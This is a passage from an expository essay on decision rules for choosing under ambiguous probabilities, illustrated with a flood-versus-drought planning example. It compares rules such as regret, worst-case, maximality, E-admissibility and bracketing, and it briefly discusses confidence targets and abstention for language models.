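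Regret also depends on which options are considered. Suppose an engineer proposes a large reservoir that is worth 120 in drought but −20 in floods, because it would worsen flooding. Its expected value is 78 at a flood probability of 0.3 and 8 at 0.8. The best available value at 0.3 rises from 70 to 78, which raises the largest regret of flood defence from 40 to 48. The mixed scheme's largest regret stays at 42, and the reservoir's is 72. Under the regret rule, the planner should now build the mixed scheme instead of flood defence, even though the rule rejects the reservoir. The worst-case rule chooses the mixed scheme with or without the reservoir.

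Removing an option can have a similar effect. With all three original options available, the largest regret is 42 for the mixed scheme and 60 for drought defence, so the mixed scheme ranks higher. If flood defence becomes too expensive and drops out, the largest regrets become 32 and 18, and drought defence ranks higher. Ellsberg notes that, because of such reversals, someone who minimises their largest regret must violate Savage's requirement of a complete ordering.

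A defender can answer that regret measures what the planner gives up, so it should change when there is more to give up. If the 0.3 model is right, the reservoir would have been the best choice. This answer is reasonable when the list contains everything the region could build, but it is less convincing in politics, where a supporter of the mixed scheme could get it chosen by proposing a reservoir that nobody intends to build.

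### The power of one extreme prior

The worst-case rule ignores how many experts support each prior. Suppose 99 teams put the probability of floods at 0.8 and one puts it at 0.3. The lowest expected values are still 30, 20 and 38, so the planner builds the mixed scheme. Its expected value is 8 points higher than that of flood defence if the lone team is right, and 42 points lower if the others are. If the lone team raised its estimate from 0.3 to 0.39, the lowest expected value of flood defence would be 39, and the planner would build that instead.

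The planner needs a good reason to think the lone team's estimate is unreasonable before leaving it out of the set. Disagreement from the other 99 teams is weak evidence of that if they share data and methods. If the lone estimate is reasonable, the planner can still consider it without letting it determine the decision by itself.

Ellsberg proposed a rule of this kind. It combines an option's expected value under a best estimate with its lowest expected value:

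index = ρ × (value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest value).

The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the best estimate. With two teams and a best estimate of 0.55, flood defence scores 30 + 25ρ, which exceeds the mixed scheme's 38 when ρ is above 0.32. With 100 equally weighted teams, the best estimate is 0.795 and flood defence scores higher than the mixed scheme when ρ is above about 0.16. The majority's view now affects the choice, but the planner needs weights to calculate the best estimate.

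The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, avoids those weights by averaging each option's lowest and highest expected values. Its one parameter, α, is the weight on the lowest. Flood defence scores 80 − 50α and drought defence 70 − 50α, so the mixed scheme scores highest only if α is above 0.84. The rule still uses only the two extremes, so its scores are the same whether 99 teams or just one gave the estimate of 0.8.

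The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2005, assigns a weight to each prior. It then passes each expected value through a curve before averaging, so that low values count for more. The added parameter is how sharply the curve bends. With equal weights and a square-root curve, flood defence scores (√30 + √80) / 2 ≈ 7.2, equivalent to a guaranteed payoff of about 52. Flood defence therefore ranks above drought defence, whose equivalent is about 41. A straight line would give flood defence its ordinary average of 55, and increasingly sharp curves bring its value down towards 30, the lower of its two expected values. In the case with 100 teams, the one dissenting team barely affects the result.

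These softer rules reduce the influence of a single prior, but they require the planner to choose another number. The planner already could not justify weights on the models, and nothing in the climate data determines α or the shape of the curve. A planner who wants to avoid arbitrary numbers has some reason to keep the plain worst-case rule, even though it is extreme.

### When a choice is forced

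Some conclusions of the worst-case rule are much easier to defend than others. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish two standards of rationality. A choice is *objectively rational* if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, so "objective" here means only that reasonable people would agree. A choice is *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong.

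In the model, the first standard ranks one project above another only when all the priors agree, which leaves all three projects here unranked. The second standard must rank every pair, because the planner eventually has to build something. In a longer working-paper version, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) compare the two standards to those of criminal and civil law. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt and may have to leave guilt unsettled, while a civil court must decide between the two parties even when the evidence is weaker.

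Two conditions connect objective and subjective rationality. *Consistency* means that any objectively rational preference is also subjectively rational. *Caution* means that a guaranteed payoff is subjectively at least as good as an uncertain option, unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every prior. Together with axioms like those above, these conditions hold exactly when the same set of priors produces both rankings, the objective one by unanimity and the subjective one by the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule then ranks the options that unanimity leaves unranked.

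Caution is almost enough to settle the flood-or-drought example. The mixed scheme guarantees 38. Flood defence falls below 38 under the 0.3 prior, and drought defence does so under the 0.8 prior, so the priors don't unanimously favour either one over the mixed scheme. The mixed scheme therefore ranks at least as high as both under Caution.

But Caution is a very strong condition. It would also favour a guaranteed 31 over flood defence, which is worth 30 under one model and 80 under the other. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues acknowledge that this is extreme and discuss dropping the condition, which would let the planner apply the worst-case rule to a smaller set of priors than the one used for unanimity. With a range from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, the lowest value of flood defence is 40, so it beats the mixed scheme. (A related approach uses several nested sets of priors.) If the subjective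 ranking also has to satisfy full independence, the smaller set shrinks to a single prior, and the planner is back to maximising expected value. So the theorem gives the worst-case rule a clear role when a choice is forced, but someone who rejects Caution can make that choice with a single prior instead.

### Raiffa's coin toss

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone facing the unknown urn can toss a coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains.

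The planner can also toss a coin to choose between the two defences. The coin toss has an expected value of 50 at both 0.3 (half of 30 plus half of 70) and 0.8 (half of 80 plus half of 20). It therefore beats the mixed scheme, which has an expected value of 38, under every prior. If the coin toss counts as an option, the mixed scheme is dominated, and the coin toss is the best choice under the worst-case rule. Under minimax regret, the best choice is a coin weighted 60% towards flood defence, which reduces the largest regret to 24.

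The same problem arises with other payoffs. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin, the worst-case rule chooses a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. But choosing randomly between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, has an expected value of 2.40 under every prior.

Defenders of the rule reply that the timing of the toss matters. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that a coin tossed before the weather arrives can hedge only in advance. Once the weather arrives, the planner has already built one defence or the other and is fully exposed. A coin tossed afterwards would hedge properly, but the planner has to build before then.

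Akita and Nakamura go further, using two bets on the temperature in unfamiliar cities, Athens and Beijing. If you toss a coin to choose between the bets, you still end up with one uncertain bet, and you now have two cities to think about. They argue that someone who dislikes ambiguity should value the toss no more than the better bet. Their model takes the lowest expected value of each bet first and then averages over the coin. If the planner keeps the same set of priors throughout, this values the coin toss at half of 30 plus half of 20, or 25. Raiffa's method averages over the coin first and then uses the worst prior, which gives 50. The mixed scheme gives 38.

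The order of these steps should depend on where the unknown probability comes from. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models someone who believes that part of what determines the probabilities is fixed before they act and part afterwards, in which case randomising may remove only some of the ambiguity. Here, 50 is the better valuation before the toss, because the coin has no influence on the climate and the same model is right however it lands. A value of 25 would make sense if the probability of floods were 0.3 whenever the coin chose flood defence and 0.8 whenever it chose drought defence.

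The planner may still be unable to act on the result of the coin toss. If the result is flood defence, its lowest expected value is 30, and under the worst-case rule the planner should now switch to the mixed scheme, despite having learned nothing new about the weather. The planner could avoid this by signing a contract that commits the region to the result. But if homes then flooded, a public body might struggle to justify having chosen the drought defence by coin toss.

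Being able to randomise can matter a great deal when someone else controls the ambiguity. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies a principal, such as an employer, who can leave the terms of a contract ambiguous to take advantage of an ambiguity-averse agent. The principal gains nothing from the ambiguity if the agent can randomise over actions instead of having to choose a single one.

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) tested how people respond to Raiffa's argument. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. Some groups could also choose a coin bet, in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw to decide between green and yellow. The coin bet wins 50% of the time, compared with 49% for white. Some subjects first watched two short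 videos. One explained that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever colour is drawn, and the other explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed.

| | Bet on white, no videos | Bet on white, both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Coin bet available | 37% | 23% |
| No coin bet | 45% | 58% |

With only 54 to 60 people in each group, the rise from 45% to 58% could be chance. The gap between 23% and 58% is much too large to be chance, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. This gap fits the idea that many people accept Raiffa's argument when someone else will toss the coin, but do not trust a coin they have to toss in their heads. The 23% are a problem for the worst-case rule as a description of behaviour, because the rule never permits betting on white when the coin bet is available. Some choices that look like caution about unknown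 odds are probably mistakes.

Kuzmics and colleagues asked each subject for only one choice. Many experiments ask for several and then pay for one picked at random, and that random pick can act as Raiffa's coin. Baillon and colleagues (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects treated such a series of choices as a single problem. These people can look as if unknown odds don't bother them, so such experiments may undercount people with the preference Ellsberg described.

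## Treating every undominated option as permissible

Pooling and the worst-case rule each lead the planner to one option, but only by adding weights or caution that the two models do not supply. A planner unwilling to add either could rule out the clearly worse options and accept any of the others. The two common rules of this kind disagree about the mixed scheme.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

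*Maximality* permits every undominated option, meaning every option that no single alternative beats under all the priors. The economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley both worked on this rule. In the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior.

No option in the flood-or-drought example beats another under both models, so maximality permits all three. E-admissibility permits drought defence, which is best when the probability of floods is 0.3, and flood defence, which is best when it is 0.8. It excludes the mixed scheme, which is not best at any probability of floods.

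*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses a very similar example. One option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 in both. The first state has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst-case rule permits only the third option, E-admissibility permits only the first two, and maximality permits all three.

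Every E-admissible option is also undominated, so the two rules can differ only over options like the mixed scheme, which are not best under any of the priors but which no single other option beats under all of them. When there are only two options, the rules always agree.

### What pairwise comparison misses

Maximality permits the mixed scheme because it compares options in pairs, and neither defence beats the scheme under both models. Yet under each model, some other option is better. According to Schervish and colleagues, even Savage, whose axioms require a single probability, defended a forerunner of E-admissibility for groups that decide together. A committee might still adopt the mixed scheme as a compromise, but every member would think another option was better.

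Most of the disagreement disappears if the planner can randomise. Raiffa's coin toss between the two defences beats the mixed scheme under every prior, so maximality then excludes the mixed scheme too. Schervish and colleagues extend a theorem of Walley's to show that the two rules permit the same options if the planner can choose any random mixture of options and the set of priors includes its end points and everything in between.

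Whether both rules permit the coin toss depends on which priors are in the set. If the set contains only the two models, the coin toss is undominated but not E-admissible, because under either model it is worth 50 and the better defence is worth 70 or 80. If the set also includes a probability of 0.5, the coin toss ties for best at that probability, so both rules permit it.

Schervish and colleagues also construct a case with three states in which E-admissibility and maximality differ even with randomising. One option ties for best at a single point on the edge of the set of priors and is best nowhere else. E-admissibility permits it only if the set includes that point, while maximality permits it either way. The case proves that no method based on comparing pairs of options can reproduce E-admissibility in general, though this matters less to a planner, who is unlikely to know the edges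 of the set so exactly.

E-admissibility also avoids a fault that the same paper finds in the worst-case rule, which rejects both defences but accepts a coin toss between them. If E-admissibility excludes two options, it excludes any coin toss between them too. Seidenfeld has another reason to prefer E-admissibility, which is that over a series of choices the worst-case rule can require a sure loss, whereas E-admissibility only permits one (reported in Pettigrew's 2025 lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view*).

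Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives two reasons for preferring maximality to E-admissibility. One is that no single prior makes both of the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn best, so E-admissibility seems to forbid a kind of caution many people find reasonable. But each choice is between only two bets, and the two rules agree when there are only two options. E-admissibility permits either bet in each choice.

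Mogensen's other reason is better. E-admissibility permits either option in a choice between the mixed scheme and flood defence, or between the mixed scheme and drought defence, but it excludes the mixed scheme when all three are available. Under maximality, whether one option beats another never depends on what else is available. E-admissibility's dependence on the other options isn't obviously a fault, though, because when all three are available, one of the others is better than the mixed scheme under each model.

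*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) offers a compromise in which the decision-maker sets how far an undominated option may fall short of E-admissibility and still count as acceptable.

### Choosing among the options that remain

In Levi's theory, the E-admissible options go on to further tests, one of which is *security*, or how well an option does at its worst. If security means the lowest expected value across the priors, flood defence scores 30 and drought defence 20, so the planner builds flood defence. If the planner applied this measure first, as in the worst-case rule, she would choose the mixed scheme. If security instead means the lowest payoff in any state, both defences score 0, so the test doesn't decide between them.

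Using security as a second test makes the result depend on which options are on the list, as minimax regret did. Suppose drought defence becomes too expensive and drops out. The mixed scheme is now the best remaining option at 0.3, so it becomes E-admissible, and it beats flood defence on security by 38 to 30. The planner switches from flood defence to the mixed scheme because they lost an option they would not have built anyway.

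A planner without a second test has to *pick*, that is, take one of the permitted options without a reason to prefer it. People do this with identical tins on a supermarket shelf, but it is less comfortable here because the two defences are 40 points apart under one model and 60 under the other. If the region built flood defences and a drought ruined a farmer, the planner could tell the farmer only that the choice was permissible.

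Theorists also disagree about what surviving the test means. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) notes that some count every surviving option as rationally permissible. Others conclude only that the rule has not rejected it, which would leave the planner with more to decide.

### Claiming no more than the evidence supports

The main attraction of maximality is that it "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none", as Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele put it in a passage Mogensen quotes. Maximality leaves the mixed scheme and flood defence unranked, whereas the worst-case rule ranks the mixed scheme higher even though one of the two models puts it 42 points behind.

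Mogensen compares this to a common treatment of vague words. There are many acceptable places to draw the line between tall and not tall, and on this view a person is definitely tall only if they are above all of them. Likewise, flood defence is definitely better than drought defence only if it is better under every acceptable prior.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, add that a less permissive rule would forbid some options that are no worse than any other available option. Someone who cares only about how good the options are would need a separate justification for forbidding them, and it is hard to see what that justification would be.

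Maximality also limits the harm from wrongly including an unreasonable prior. It may then permit an option that it should have excluded, but it will never exclude one that it should have permitted. Under the worst-case rule, one extra prior can change which option the planner must build. But maximality excludes fewer options as the set of priors grows, and it may exclude almost none if the set is wide enough.

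### Two charities

Mogensen's example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States for an average of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets that cost about $4.50 each to buy and distribute. In 2018, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for roughly every $4,500. The choice seems easy for someone who wants to do the most good and counts everyone's welfare equally.

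The difficulty comes from indirect effects. Mogensen gives the example of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Less dramatic acts also have consequences that continue for centuries, and if future people count as much as present ones, those consequences could easily outweigh the immediate benefit. One conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom is that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Even a tiny effect of bed nets on that risk, in either direction, would then matter more than the lives they save directly.

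Saving children might increase the population, or it might reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies use different methods and reach different answers. A larger population would strain the environment more but might also produce more inventions, and it is unclear which effect would matter more in the long run.

Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set of priors includes at least one under which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. Maximality then permits a donation to either charity. Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. The same is probably true of projects that aim directly at improving the distant future, because nobody can observe whether they work.

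The argument applies well beyond charity. Suppose the planner's two models give floods probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, so that flood defence beats drought defence by 20 points under the first and 60 under the second. Now suppose the planner also counts effects on the distant future, and reasonable priors put the difference between the two defences' long-term effects anywhere from −100 to 100 points. Flood defence no longer beats drought defence under every prior, so what was an easy choice becomes one where either option is permissible.

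How seriously to take this depends on how wide the set of priors should be. Mogensen relies on intuition for the claim that it must be so wide, and admits having no proof. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill disagree with Mogensen about some projects aimed at the future. In a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, they doubt that any reasonable prior would put the benefit of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Kollin and colleagues reply that such efforts can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. These examples make it hard to be confident that every reasonable prior favours acting, but they do not show how likely the harm is.

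E-admissibility may be less permissive in this case. A prior that ranks Make-A-Wish above bed nets might do so because, on that prior, bed nets are likely to cause harmful population growth. It would then presumably rank a family planning charity even higher. If every prior that ranks Make-A-Wish above bed nets ranks some other option higher still, then Make-A-Wish, like the mixed scheme, is undominated but never best, and E-admissibility excludes it. Mogensen suggests this possibility but doubts that suitable alternatives exist, since a family planning programme also has uncertain side effects. Even if they exist, E-admissibility would still leave the donor to choose between bed nets and family planning.

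Mogensen does not treat the argument as a refutation of maximality. He is inclined to believe that bed nets are the better choice, though he knows of no decision theory that supports this without understating how uncertain the long run is. A donor could get a definite answer by pooling the priors, but the answer would depend on weights for the distant future that are even harder to justify than weights for two climate models.

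### Bracketing

Most people would choose the bed nets without thinking about population growth in the year 3000. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this habit into a rule they call *bracketing*, in which you set aside the consequences you cannot weigh and decide based on the rest.

They illustrate it with a simplified version of the two-charity example. Bed nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and a wish from Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future people get −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if resources last. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the money goes to Make-A-Wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to bed nets.

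| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people (expected value) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Neither option has the higher total under every prior, so maximality permits both. But the uncertainty is all in the column for future people, and without that column bed nets are ahead 10 to 1.

One of the rule's two versions, *bottom-up bracketing*, drops each affected person for whom the priors disagree about which option is better, then adds up the effects on the rest. This can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose option A gives one person 1 and option B gives that person nothing. A also gives 10 to one of two other people, and B gives 20 to the other. An event of completely unknown probability would swap which of the two benefits from A and which from B. The total is 11 for A and 20 for B whether or not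 the event happens. But the priors disagree about which option is better for each of those two people, so bottom-up bracketing drops them both and chooses A because it is better for the first person.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down bracketing*, which means finding the largest groups of people for whom all the priors agree on which option is better, and choosing that option if the groups do not conflict. In this case, the priors agree about all three people taken together, so the choice is B. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children, so the choice is bed nets.

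Bracketing does not help the planner choose between flood defence and drought defence if flood defence benefits people in the valley and drought defence benefits farmers. Under every prior, flood defence is better for the valley and drought defence is better for the farmers. The priors differ only on which group stands to gain more, so there is nothing to set aside.

The result also depends on how the planner groups people. Suppose the whole region counts as one beneficiary, and flood defence brings one extra point to a neighbouring town. The models differ on which option is best for the region, so bracketing ignores the region and recommends flood defence because of the town's one point. If the planner counts the valley and the farmers separately, bracketing again gives no answer. Kollin and colleagues suggest using very small units, such as short episodes in a person's life or small regions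 of space and time. This would rule out counting the whole region as one beneficiary, but the planner would still need a reason to use small units beyond the fact that they give sensible results.

The town's one point also illustrates an objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden to principles of this kind. The models disagree widely about which defence is better for the region, so there is no tie for the extra point to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a particular view of how reasons add up. On their view, a person provides no reason either way when the priors disagree about which option is better for that person. This is coherent, but it lets a very small known benefit decide the choice even when a very large uncertain one is at stake.

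Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give an example with three options and two people, shown here with floods and drought as the two states.

| Option | Person 1, in either state | Person 2, in floods | Person 2, in drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two climate models rank A and B differently for Person 2, who does slightly better with A at 0.3 (7.6 against 7.4) and much worse at 0.8 (3.6 against 16.4). Bracketing therefore leaves out Person 2 and ranks A above B, because Person 1 gets 2 with A and 1 with B. The models also rank B and C differently for Person 2, so bracketing ranks B above C. But C is better than A for Person 2 in both states, by enough to outweigh Person 1's loss, so C ranks above A. Every option ends up ranked below another because the effects left out differ between comparisons.

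Maximality on its own never produces such a circle. It would forbid all three options if applied to the bracketed ranking, so Kollin and colleagues replace it with a rule that permits all three in this case. They also propose a way of planning ahead that prevents the circle from leading someone to pay for a series of pointless swaps. They are not confident it is the best version and suspect it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information.

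If bracketing survives these objections, it mostly favours acting on near-term effects, since those are usually the ones people can weigh. It would give Mogensen's donor a reason to choose bed nets by treating the distant future, where most of the value may lie, as irrelevant to the choice.

### Whether the rules recommend themselves

Another way to test a decision rule is to apply it to the choice of a decision rule. Suppose the planner must leave instructions for a deputy without knowing which decision the deputy will face. If the planner's rule forbids telling the deputy to follow it, something seems wrong with the rule. Pettigrew and colleagues call such a rule *self-undermining* and argue that it cannot be correct. Maximising expected value under a single prior always passes the test, as long as the choice does not affect the state of the world.

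The worst-case rule can fail it. Take Ellsberg's three-colour urn again, with 30 red balls and 60 others, which here are black or yellow. Suppose the deputy is equally likely to face either of two choices.

| Choice | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| First | Black, with a £1 bonus | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Second | Red or yellow, with a £1 bonus | £11 | £1 | £11 |
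| Second | Black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Under the worst-case rule, the deputy should take the bet on red in the first choice and the bet on black or yellow in the second. Whatever colour comes up, that plan is worth an average of £5 across the two choices, while the opposite plan is worth £6. The worst-case rule therefore favours the opposite plan when it is applied to whole plans.

E-admissibility and maximality do better because they permit either bet in each choice, so the deputy can follow them and adopt the £6 plan. But the deputy can also end up with the £5 plan while following them, even though both rules reject that plan when the planner compares whole plans.

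Picking at random causes the same kind of trouble. Suppose the region may be offered a contract that pays 100 if there is a flood, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the set of priors runs from 0.3 to 0.8, both rules permit the deputy either to buy or to decline at any price between 30 and 80. A deputy who tosses a coin in that range does about 3 points worse on average than one who buys whenever the price is below 55. The gap is the same under every prior in the set, so the coin-tossing plan is impermissible under both rules. This example applies a result from Pettigrew's lecture to the planner's numbers. The result does not make 55 the correct limit, since every other fixed limit between 30 and 80 is best under some prior in the set.

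Earlier work was more critical. A blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, assumed that people pick at random among permitted options. It found that every rule it tested, judged by that rule's own standards, did worse than maximising expected value at the midpoint of the range. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, concluded that nearly all rules for sets of priors undermine themselves. The 2025 paper is less critical of E-admissibility and maximality because it also considers people who do not pick at random. Someone who chooses one prior from the set and uses it for every decision follows both rules, and both also permit adopting that plan.

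E-admissibility permits only such plans if which decision comes up has no bearing on the weather. Maximality also permits only such plans when the planner has precise probabilities for the decisions that might come up, and those probabilities are spread over a wide enough variety of decisions. This brings both rules close to Pettigrew's view that several single priors can each be rational.

A planner who settles on 0.55 for the sake of consistency still regards neither defence as better than the other, and can tell residents so, whereas a planner who believes 0.55 thinks flood defence is better by 10 points. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that it is fair to ask why consistency across decisions should matter to someone who will face only one. A planner choosing a single flood or drought scheme can reasonably ignore it, but an agency that expects to buy many contracts at different prices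 has a good reason to fix a limit in advance and keep to it, even if it cannot justify that limit over another.

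## Requiring stronger evidence before leaving the default

A planner who accepts any undominated option may have to pick one without a reason to prefer it. The planner could instead keep the default until the evidence for a change is strong enough. With a single probability of floods, how bad each possible mistake would be determines how strong the evidence must be. If two models conflict, the planner also has to decide whether the change must be better under both models or only one.

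### The costs of two errors

Suppose the region already has the mixed scheme, and the planner is considering replacing it with flood defence. If the planner replaces it and drought comes, the region gets 0 instead of 38, a loss of 38. If the planner keeps it and floods come, the region gets 38 instead of 100, a loss of 62. When the probability of floods is p, flood defence has the higher expected value if

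p × 62 > (1 − p) × 38,

which is true when p is above 0.38. In general,

threshold = cost of wrongly changing / (cost of wrongly changing + cost of wrongly keeping the default).

The threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally harmful, and 0.9 when wrongly changing is nine times as harmful as wrongly keeping the default. Here it is below 0.5, so the losses alone are no reason for the planner to be especially reluctant to build flood defence. If dismantling the mixed scheme added a loss of 20 points, wrongly changing would lose 58 points and wrongly keeping the default 42, and the threshold would rise to 0.58.

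The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists have to make this kind of judgement too. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example is that we should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. (Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave the accepting to others.)

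The formula supports Rudner, but only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold. If every payoff in the flood-or-drought example were a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be 0.38. A different argument is needed to justify more caution in a very large decision than in a small one with the same ratio.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a version of this threshold for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an unclear input, a form of *abstention*. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and d for abstaining. If the most probable answer has probability m, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − m. *Chow's rule* is therefore to answer only if m is at least 1 − d. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the system should answer only when its best answer is at least 80% likely to be right.

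The mixed scheme is a little like abstaining, since it avoids a bet on either floods or drought. It falls 62 points short of the best result, while the wrong defence falls 100 short, so its loss on Chow's scale is 0.62. The planner should then build one of the defences whenever floods or drought has a probability of at least 0.38, which is always the case. If the scheme's result were 60 instead of 38, the threshold would be 0.6, and the planner would keep the scheme when the probability of floods was between 0.4 and 0.6.

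### Confidence targets for language models

Language models often guess when they do not know an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this partly on how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. They propose putting a *confidence target* t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

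q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when q is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper gives 2, which does not fit its formula) and 9 points for 0.9. Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties.

Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does in practice, but this harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets if the instructions state them. A single model can then do best at every target by changing how often it abstains. If the instructions leave out the penalty, a cautious model will do better when the penalty is large and a bold one when it is small.

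Training a model to follow a stated target has proved difficult. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model made errors at about the same rate whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a step in the training method. The method compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose half of the responses are wrong and half abstain. After the division, the wrong ones score −1 and the abstentions score +1, whether the original penalty was 1 point or 9. The division therefore removes the size of the penalty, which the model needs to learn how cautious to be.

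He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the scores at high targets because very large penalties made training unstable. This scaling does not affect when answering is worthwhile. They tested a small model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still well below 90%, so the model must have answered some questions on which its chance of being right was below the target.

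How well a threshold works depends on the quality of the probability it applies to. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Raising the threshold would do little good if stated confidence is no more informative than the step number.

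### Evidence strong enough for both models

The planner's problem is different because there are two probabilities to compare with the threshold. Suppose the default is drought defence. Flood defence meets the ordinary threshold of 0.5 under the model that gives 0.8 but not under the one that gives 0.3, and the same is true at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.85 flood defence fails under both models, but it would also fail if they gave 0.75 and 0.8, when their disagreement would not matter. The planner could apply the threshold to a pooled probability, but the answer would again depend on the weights given to the models.

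A more direct solution is to keep the ordinary threshold and require it to hold under every prior. We can then calculate how strong new evidence must be using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The 0.3 model starts with odds of 3 to 7 for floods, so the evidence must favour floods by a ratio of more than 7/3, or about 2.3, to raise that model's probability of floods above 0.5. The 0.8 model's probability is already above 0.5. That model starts with odds of 1 to 4 for drought, so drought defence becomes better under both models only if the evidence favours drought by a ratio of more than 4.

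| New evidence | 0.3 model moves to | 0.8 model moves to | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours drought, 5 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.44 | Drought defence under both |
| Favours drought, 2 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 | Models disagree |
| Favours floods, 2 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.89 | Models disagree |
| Favours floods, 3 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.92 | Flood defence under both |

Anything between these two limits leaves the conflict in place. The costs of the errors and the disagreement between the models combine in a simple way:

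required likelihood ratio = (cost of wrongly changing / cost of wrongly keeping the default) × (odds against the change being right, under the least favourable prior).

With equal costs and the 0.3 model, this is 1 × 7/3. If wrongly building flood defence were nine times as costly as wrongly keeping drought defence, it would be 9 × 7/3 = 21.

A ratio just above 7/3 brings the models into agreement, but it is not very strong evidence. If drought is coming, the probability of seeing evidence that favours floods by at least a given ratio is at most 1 divided by that ratio. This limit is about 43% for a ratio of 7/3 and just under 5% for a ratio of 21. A planner who wants protection against misleading evidence therefore has a separate reason to ask for more than the minimum.

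The main weakness of this requirement is that it lets the most sceptical team block a change. If one more team put the probability of floods at 0.05, the required ratio would rise from 7/3 to 19. If a team gave floods a probability of zero, no evidence would be enough. As with the worst-case rule, the result depends heavily on which priors the planner considers reasonable. The calculation also assumes that the teams agree on the likelihood ratio. If one team thinks a wet decade is strong evidence of future floods and another thinks it is weak, the planner has to update each team's prior with that team's ratio before checking whether both results favour the change.

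### Bewley's rule

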